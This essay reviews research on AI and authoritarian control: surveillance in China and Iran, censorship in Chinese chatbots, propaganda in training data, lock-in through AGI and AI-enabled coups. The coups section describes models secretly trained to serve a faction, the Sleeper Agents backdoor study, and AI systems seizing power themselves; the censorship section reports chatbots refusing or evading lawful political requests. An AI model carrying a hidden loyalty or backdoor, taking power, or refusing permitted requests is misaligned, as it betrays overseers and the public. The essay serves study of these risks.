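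Carrozza and colleagues also cite the China Dissent Monitor, a Freedom House project that counts protests and other acts of dissent. It has recorded a continuing rise in incidents even as digital control has deepened, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has given Beijing total control. But the count depends on how well the project finds incidents, and it can't show how many there would have been without surveillance. The rise is also compatible with Beraja and colleagues' finding that facial recognition dampens surges in unrest, since a smaller surge still adds to the total.

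Much of this protest is about unpaid wages, land seizures, pollution and local corruption, which Beijing can blame on local officials. More protest could also leave the central government better informed, because it can learn from a strike over wages which county is in trouble.

After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Many women kept defying the rules, and in January 2026 millions of people took to the streets. The cameras failed to prevent this uprising, and the regime survived because enough armed men were willing to shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival to extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

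### The people behind the software

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance also relies mainly on people. Informers report on those around them, police keep watch on listed individuals, and the Communist Party has members in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods who can help. The party built this network first, and technology makes it more effective. Carrozza and colleagues similarly stress neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations.

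If Pei is right, software errors matter less in China than the calibration dilemma implies, because an informer can tell the police that a flagged person is harmless. An informer can also overhear a complaint that never reaches a phone. But informers have their own reasons to lie or exaggerate, so relying on them brings back part of the problem that AI was supposed to solve.

Pei's account also implies that other countries will find China's system hard to copy, because they can buy the cameras but not an organization like the Communist Party. Carrozza and colleagues worry more about exports, because they think ready-made surveillance packages let aspiring autocrats quickly gain abilities that China took decades to build. Both could be true if the packages help a government find its opponents but leave it short of people to act on what it finds. Lian (2026) calls this shortage *Authoritarian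 AI's Last-Mile Problem* and argues that "seeing is not enforcing", so the ruler still has to worry about the loyalty of the people who do the enforcing.

### Censorship in chatbots

Autocrats can also censor chatbots. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the think tank CEIAS.

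In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

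The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the Chinese models released before the rules took effect. This suggests that regulation is a cause, although Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. When asked in English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of the otherwise identical requests about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about a fictional place. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed users in Chinese cities to official channels. American models also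 refused more of the requests about China (23%) than of those about the foreign democracy (none).

In Chinese, the gap between China and the foreign democracy shrank by 42 percentage points. The models were also more evasive. They neither helped nor openly refused in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. A study that counted only refusals would miss these evasions.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise something and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise in *support* of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors concentrated on posts that could bring people together and left up a lot of criticism, from which rulers can learn what policies are failing.

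The chatbots are less selective. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, although most of the models could distinguish criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests. This is possibly because a company risks more by allowing too much than by refusing too much. Liu and colleagues argue that these refusals make the system less informative for the ruler, because they suppress criticism that the ruler could learn from. However, the company can still keep a record of the requests its chatbot refuses. A state with access to those records could find out who wants to organise a petition, at least until people stop making such requests.

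### Propaganda in, propaganda out

State propaganda also gets into models that no autocrat controls. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. Further training on this material made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds state media from 136 countries in training data.

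This helps a government that wants to influence people abroad, but it is less helpful to an official who asks a model what the public thinks of a policy, since part of the answer may be the government's own line. That would be the spiral that Farrell, Newman and Wallace describe, though these studies don't test whether officials use models this way.

AI also makes propaganda easier to write. According to AI News, OpenAI reported that groups based in China had used generative AI to monitor online discussion of human rights protests and to smear dissidents. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, covers the use of language models to monitor public opinion in ethnic minority languages.

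*Spirals of Delusion* warned in 2022 that a government that fills public debate with disinformation may divide its opponents but will find it harder to tell what people believe. A propaganda department can keep a list of its own fake accounts and exclude them when it measures public opinion. It will have more trouble excluding accounts run by local officials, who want Beijing to believe the support is real.

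## The view that advanced AI could make autocracy permanent or bring it to democracies

Cameras can help autocrats find dissidents, but people still have to arrest them. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) considered what might happen if machines could do that too. He listed four ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including "robust totalitarianism", meaning total political control that the usual causes of regime collapse can no longer end. He had in mind autonomous weapons, software that detects lies or manipulates people, and sensors and digital records that cover nearly everything people do. He thought democracies were at risk too, because these technologies could shift power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders.

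Dafoe found it plausible that search queries, emails and location data would soon reveal a person's intentions, psychology and social circle. This would mainly help those able to use the information, so it would probably strengthen governments. But he also thought very thorough surveillance might help countries check that others were keeping an agreement on AI, or stop someone from building a weapon that could destroy the world.

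Dafoe's most important point for the later debate is that a dictator with autonomous weapons could repress people without the consent of officers and troops, who have sometimes refused to take part. AI might also help citizens, for example by letting a voter promise to support a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate did the same. Dafoe expected personal AI advisers to arrive only when AI was close to human level. Chatbots that can explain a budget or draft a petition came much sooner, although Chinese chatbots often refuse to help with petitions.

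Much of Dafoe's agenda consists of questions, such as how cheap and effective AI will make surveillance. He wants researchers to map trends in repression and propose safeguards. He does not estimate how likely robust totalitarianism is.

### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan had tried to estimate this ten years earlier in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He distinguishes totalitarian regimes from ordinary dictatorships by their aim of remaking human nature. Totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and in his view they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power.

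None of the main totalitarian regimes lasted long. In draft extracts he posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before losing the war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. Mao's successor Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world just got lucky.

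His answer depends on succession, because a regime can last only if each new generation of leaders is as committed as the one before. But a country that competes with freer ones has to let its future leaders learn from abroad or fall behind, and what they see there weakens their commitment. In a 2010 post on Econlib, he blames the Soviet collapse on Mikhail Gorbachev's generation, who "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He concludes that the greatest dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and any move towards world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from or compete with.

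In his chapter, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He would lower the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if the number fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, but they show that he worries almost entirely about a world without rival countries. He also suggests that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could lead to such a government. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

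### Solving the succession problem

Caplan wrote little about AI. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the connection in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They argue that it would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals almost perfectly and to build an institution that pursued them for millions of years. It would work roughly like this:

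1. The founders train an AI system that understands their goals well enough to apply them to cases they never thought of.
2. They store identical copies in many places. Error correction, which compares copies and repairs any differences, keeps the goals from drifting as human traditions do.
3. Other AI systems run the police, the army and the economy. They can learn new facts and methods.
4. Whenever there is doubt about whether these systems still follow the original goals, someone or something reloads a stored copy and asks it.

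*The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a paper from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution. A dictator could do the same, and death would then no longer limit how long their values last.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that this would be possible under two large conditions, but does not predict that anyone will meet them. Someone must know how to build AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and the institution must be strong enough to defeat any challenger.

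*Stable totalitarianism* (2024), by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, roughly estimates a 5% chance that a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to use it this way would succeed. After allowing for the chance that nobody gets that far, it puts the overall risk over about the next century below 1%. Caplan's 5% figure covers ten centuries, which comes to about 0.5% per century if the risk is constant, so the two estimates are close. Neither comes from data, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its figure could be far off in either direction.

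### Rulers who need fewer people

The Soviet Union fell only partly because its top leaders lacked ruthlessness. In August 1991, hardliners who were willing to use force detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Soldiers can stop a ruler only if enough of them refuse orders. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general in charge of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison for five years. The leadership found other commanders, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

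Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), offers a way to think about what happens if AI replaces the people a ruler depends on. The selectorate is everyone who might have a say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in office. This coalition can include millions of voters in a democracy, but may be a few thousand officers, officials and business owners in a dictatorship.

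Here is a simplified version of the theory's mathematics. A ruler divides a sum *R* among a winning coalition of *W* people from a selectorate of *S*. Each member gets *R/W*. A member who helps a rival take over may not get a place in the new coalition. If the rival chooses at random, the chance is *W/S*, so the expected reward for switching sides is:

*(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S*

Suppose that *R* is $1 billion and *S* is one million people. With a coalition of 10,000, a loyal member gets $100,000 and a defector can expect $1,000. With a coalition of 100, a loyal member gets $10 million and a defector can still expect only $1,000. The ruler of the smaller coalition could keep most of the money and still give every member a strong reason to stay. The ruler also has less reason to spend on schools or hospitals, because it is easy to pay 100 people directly.

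AI police and soldiers would shrink the coalition a ruler depends on by replacing people whose refusal to obey could bring the ruler down. Today's AI does only a little of this. Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers, but people still make the arrests.

Rulers also need people to work and pay taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could end this dependence. They compare it to the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil. A government that gets its money from oil needs educated, productive citizens less, so it has less reason to invest in them or listen to them. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies could get their income from data centres in the same way. Norway escaped the curse, which Drago and Laine credit to the strong democratic institutions it had before it found oil.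 They therefore want countries to strengthen their institutions before AI replaces most workers, and to spread AI that makes people more productive.

The evidence that oil makes countries autocratic is weaker than the analogy between AI and oil suggests. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over much longer periods, found that growing dependence on resources did not make them more autocratic. Some Gulf monarchies also spend lavishly on citizens whose work they hardly need, partly to keep them content. A ruler with reliable AI police and soldiers would have less reason to do this, so workers' loss of bargaining power would probably be most dangerous if rulers also had such forces.

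### AI-enabled coups

The same mechanism could work in a democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how a small group might seize power by using AI in place of the many people a coup once needed. An elected leader could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the head of government above everything else, then order those systems to ignore a court ruling or an election result. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

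Another route starts inside an AI company, where an executive or a few engineers could train a model to appear neutral while secretly serving them. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass on the same loyalty. Years later, the army might buy those systems without anyone in the government knowing whom they served.

Part of this is already technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But reacting to a date is much simpler than recognising a chance to help someone seize power and hiding the plan from everyone else.

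A company's leaders might not need a secret loyalty. If AI came to do most of the company's research, its best internal models could become far more capable than any available to the public or the government. A few people with sole access to those models could use them to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a political campaign. Normally they would need hundreds of staff, any of whom could object or talk to a journalist, but with AI doing the work, fewer people would be in a position to do so.

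Less dramatic changes are already under way. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems. Three were the Xinjiang platform, Moscow's facial-recognition system Sfera, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The others were British facial-recognition vans, number-plate cameras from the American company Flock Safety, and an algorithm that Amsterdam built to check welfare applications. The researchers found that similar features enabled authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected large differences. These features included police use of data that officials had collected for other purposes, gaps in regulation, and human reviewers who did not do their job.

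They also found that scattered systems can be as hard to hold to account as centralised ones, because every agency and supplier can pass responsibility to another. However, Sania and colleagues chose systems for which they could find public documentation in English, and six cases can't show how common these problems are. Some cities in democracies have also abandoned such systems, which nobody in Xinjiang could make the authorities do. Amsterdam dropped its welfare algorithm after a trial revealed bias, and American cities including Austin and Evanston ended their contracts with Flock after public opposition.

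### Why it might not happen

No ruler has governed through AI enforcers, and nobody has carried out a coup like the ones Davidson and colleagues describe. The case for worrying therefore rests on forecasts and on an argument that is weaker in some parts than in others.

A ruler who replaces the army with machines still has to trust whoever builds, updates and repairs them. In selectorate theory's terms, the ruler now depends on a smaller coalition whose members each have more power. Ten engineers who can switch off every drone are at least as dangerous to a dictator as ten generals. Advanced AI might also take over the maintenance, but then the ruler would have to trust the AI.

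The AI might not deserve that trust. One contributor to the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for disloyal AI systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to give the systems a great deal of control, and could not easily use other people to keep them in check. This is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but a coup that failed in this way could leave the AI in charge.

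Rival states are another obstacle. To rule one country permanently, a regime must keep up with the rest of the world or defeat it, and 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist strongly. Most autocracies also depend on foreign chips, so an isolated regime could run short of hardware for its AI enforcers. But a regime could do enormous harm without lasting a thousand years. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has twice handed power from father to son without advanced AI.

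A coup in a democracy would not need to overcome most of these obstacles. It would have to succeed only once, in one country, perhaps before rivals had time to react, so it is a more urgent concern than permanent world totalitarianism, though less of the older literature is about it.

### Safeguards in democracies

The European Union has gone furthest in banning particular uses of AI. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. Police may run recorded footage through facial recognition under looser rules, and the Act does not cover national security or the military.

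In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride events. Digital-rights groups said the law broke the Act. Well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, by the organisers' estimate, and the police decided not to fine them.

The United States has no comparable federal law, so its AI companies' own terms matter more. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but in early 2026 the company refused to let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked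 the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The dispute shows that such limits guarantee little, because the government can punish a company that refuses and turn to a competitor. It is also uncomfortable for a democracy to rely on a private company to decide what its army may do, particularly when some of the coup scenarios begin inside such companies. Outside pressure can sometimes help. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers.

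Another idea is to build the refusal into the AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should refuse to break the law even when their superiors order them to. This would restore part of the check that soldiers and officials once provided. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution covers the company's general-access models, but not necessarily specialised ones, such as any it might build for an army.

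An AI that obeys the law also protects people only as far as the law does. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, so an AI system could help compile them into detailed profiles without breaking the law. A leader who controls the legislature could also change the law to permit what it now forbids.

Technical design could limit what officials see. Dafoe suggested using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer analyse data without decrypting them, to search for evidence of crime without exposing everyone's records. Few governments seem interested so far. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) write that public-sector AI almost never has privacy and interpretability safeguards switched on by default. They urge machine-learning researchers to work on these safeguards and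 on tools that help people resist surveillance. Even with encryption, whoever runs the search decides what to look for. Police in Xinjiang could use it to find everyone who has WhatsApp without reading their messages.
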